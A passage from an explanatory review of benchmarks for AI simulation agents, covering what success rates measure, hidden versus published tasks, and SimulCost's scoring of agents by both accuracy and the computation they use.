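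Tests that use open software can still measure different things. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) lists a newer result of 88.2% on the basic cases for Foam-Agent, the system with the best scores on CFDLLMBench. That is the share of cases that ran, so it is comparable to the earlier 84%, not the 34%. According to *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), several other tests of engineering agents check only whether the simulation runs.

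Hidden tasks also limit what outsiders can check. PaperBenchX has published 12 of its 93 tasks and kept the other 81 private so that developers can't train on them. Three of the 12 need commercial software that PaperBenchX can't redistribute, so outsiders can run only nine as supplied. Of the 93 tasks, 71 were not completed by any agent, and outsiders can't tell how many of the hidden ones are hard and how many have a flawed rubric.

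Keeping the answers out of training data is still a good reason to keep tasks private, but publishing tasks lets other researchers find and correct problems. Zhang and colleagues, the CompMat-Bench team, looked through AutoMat's released data and found that at least 31 of its 85 claims came from a single paper. AutoMat's success rates therefore depend heavily on that paper, and the usual margin of error, about 11 percentage points either way, is too small because it assumes the 85 claims are independent.

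A reasonable compromise would be to let independent experts inspect the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and to publish the tasks once a newer version replaces them. Outsiders would still depend on the builders to run new agents, but they would at least learn later whether the tasks had been sound.

### Scoring agents on what they spend

All these benchmarks treat computing as the builders' expense, so an agent that wastes most of its allowance before finding the answer gets the same score as one that finds it in a single short run. The first agent would cost more for a researcher who pays for the computing.

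*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on both accuracy and the amount of computation they use. Its main results cover 11 simulators for fluids, solids and plasmas. In each task, the agent chooses one setting, such as the fineness of the grid, while the others stay fixed. In a typical two-dimensional flow simulation, halving the cell width creates four times as many cells and often requires twice as many time steps, in which case the more accurate run takes eight times as much computation.

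Cao and colleagues measured the computation used by each of eleven simulators as the number of arithmetic operations it needs for given settings. This number is the same on a laptop as on a supercomputer, while clock time depends on the machine and may include the time the model spends thinking. They couldn't work out the number for a twelfth simulator, the plasma program EPOCH, so they timed it on fixed hardware and reported the result separately.

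They compare the agent with a parameter scan, the ordinary method of trying preset values in order until the result is accurate enough. The efficiency score is

$$E = \frac{C_{\text{ref}}}{C_{\text{agent}}} \times S$$

where *C*<sub>agent</sub> is what the agent spent and *S* is 1 if its result is accurate enough and 0 if not. The reference cost *C*<sub>ref</sub> depends on the kind of task. When the agent gets only one guess, it is the cost of the cheapest adequate setting that the scan found. When the agent gets up to ten trials, it is the cost of the entire scan. If the scan needed 100 million operations and the agent succeeded with 250 million, *E* is 0.4.

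The five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose an adequate setting on the first guess in 45% to 62% of tasks. At the highest accuracy level, the success rate fell to between 34% and 50%. Successful guesses typically used two to six times as much computing as necessary. With ten trials, the success rate rose to between 66% and 81%, but the models used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as the scan.

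The comparison overstates the models' efficiency relative to the scan's, because the models' averages leave out failed tasks. The scan has no failures to leave out, since the researchers had removed every task it couldn't solve. Cao and colleagues report that counting the models' failures doesn't change their conclusions.

The models wasted computing in two ways. Some jumped between distant values and settled on a result that wasn't accurate enough. Others started with an unnecessarily fine grid and then made tiny adjustments. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort made no significant difference. Showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet examples of earlier runs improved its first guesses but made it perform worse when it had ten trials, apparently because it stayed too close to the examples.

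Cao and colleagues sensibly recommend that models call a scanning program instead of searching by themselves. But when the researchers let a model choose the starting point for a search program, the success rate rose by 8.6% and the cost doubled because the model started from settings that were too fine.

The scan may lose its advantage when researchers have to adjust several settings that affect one another, as they often do. Trying 20 values of one setting takes 20 simulations, but trying every combination of 20 values for three settings takes 20³, or 8,000. A model could save a lot of computing by using physics to rule out most of those combinations. SimulCost doesn't test this because the exhaustive scan needed for comparison would take too much computing.
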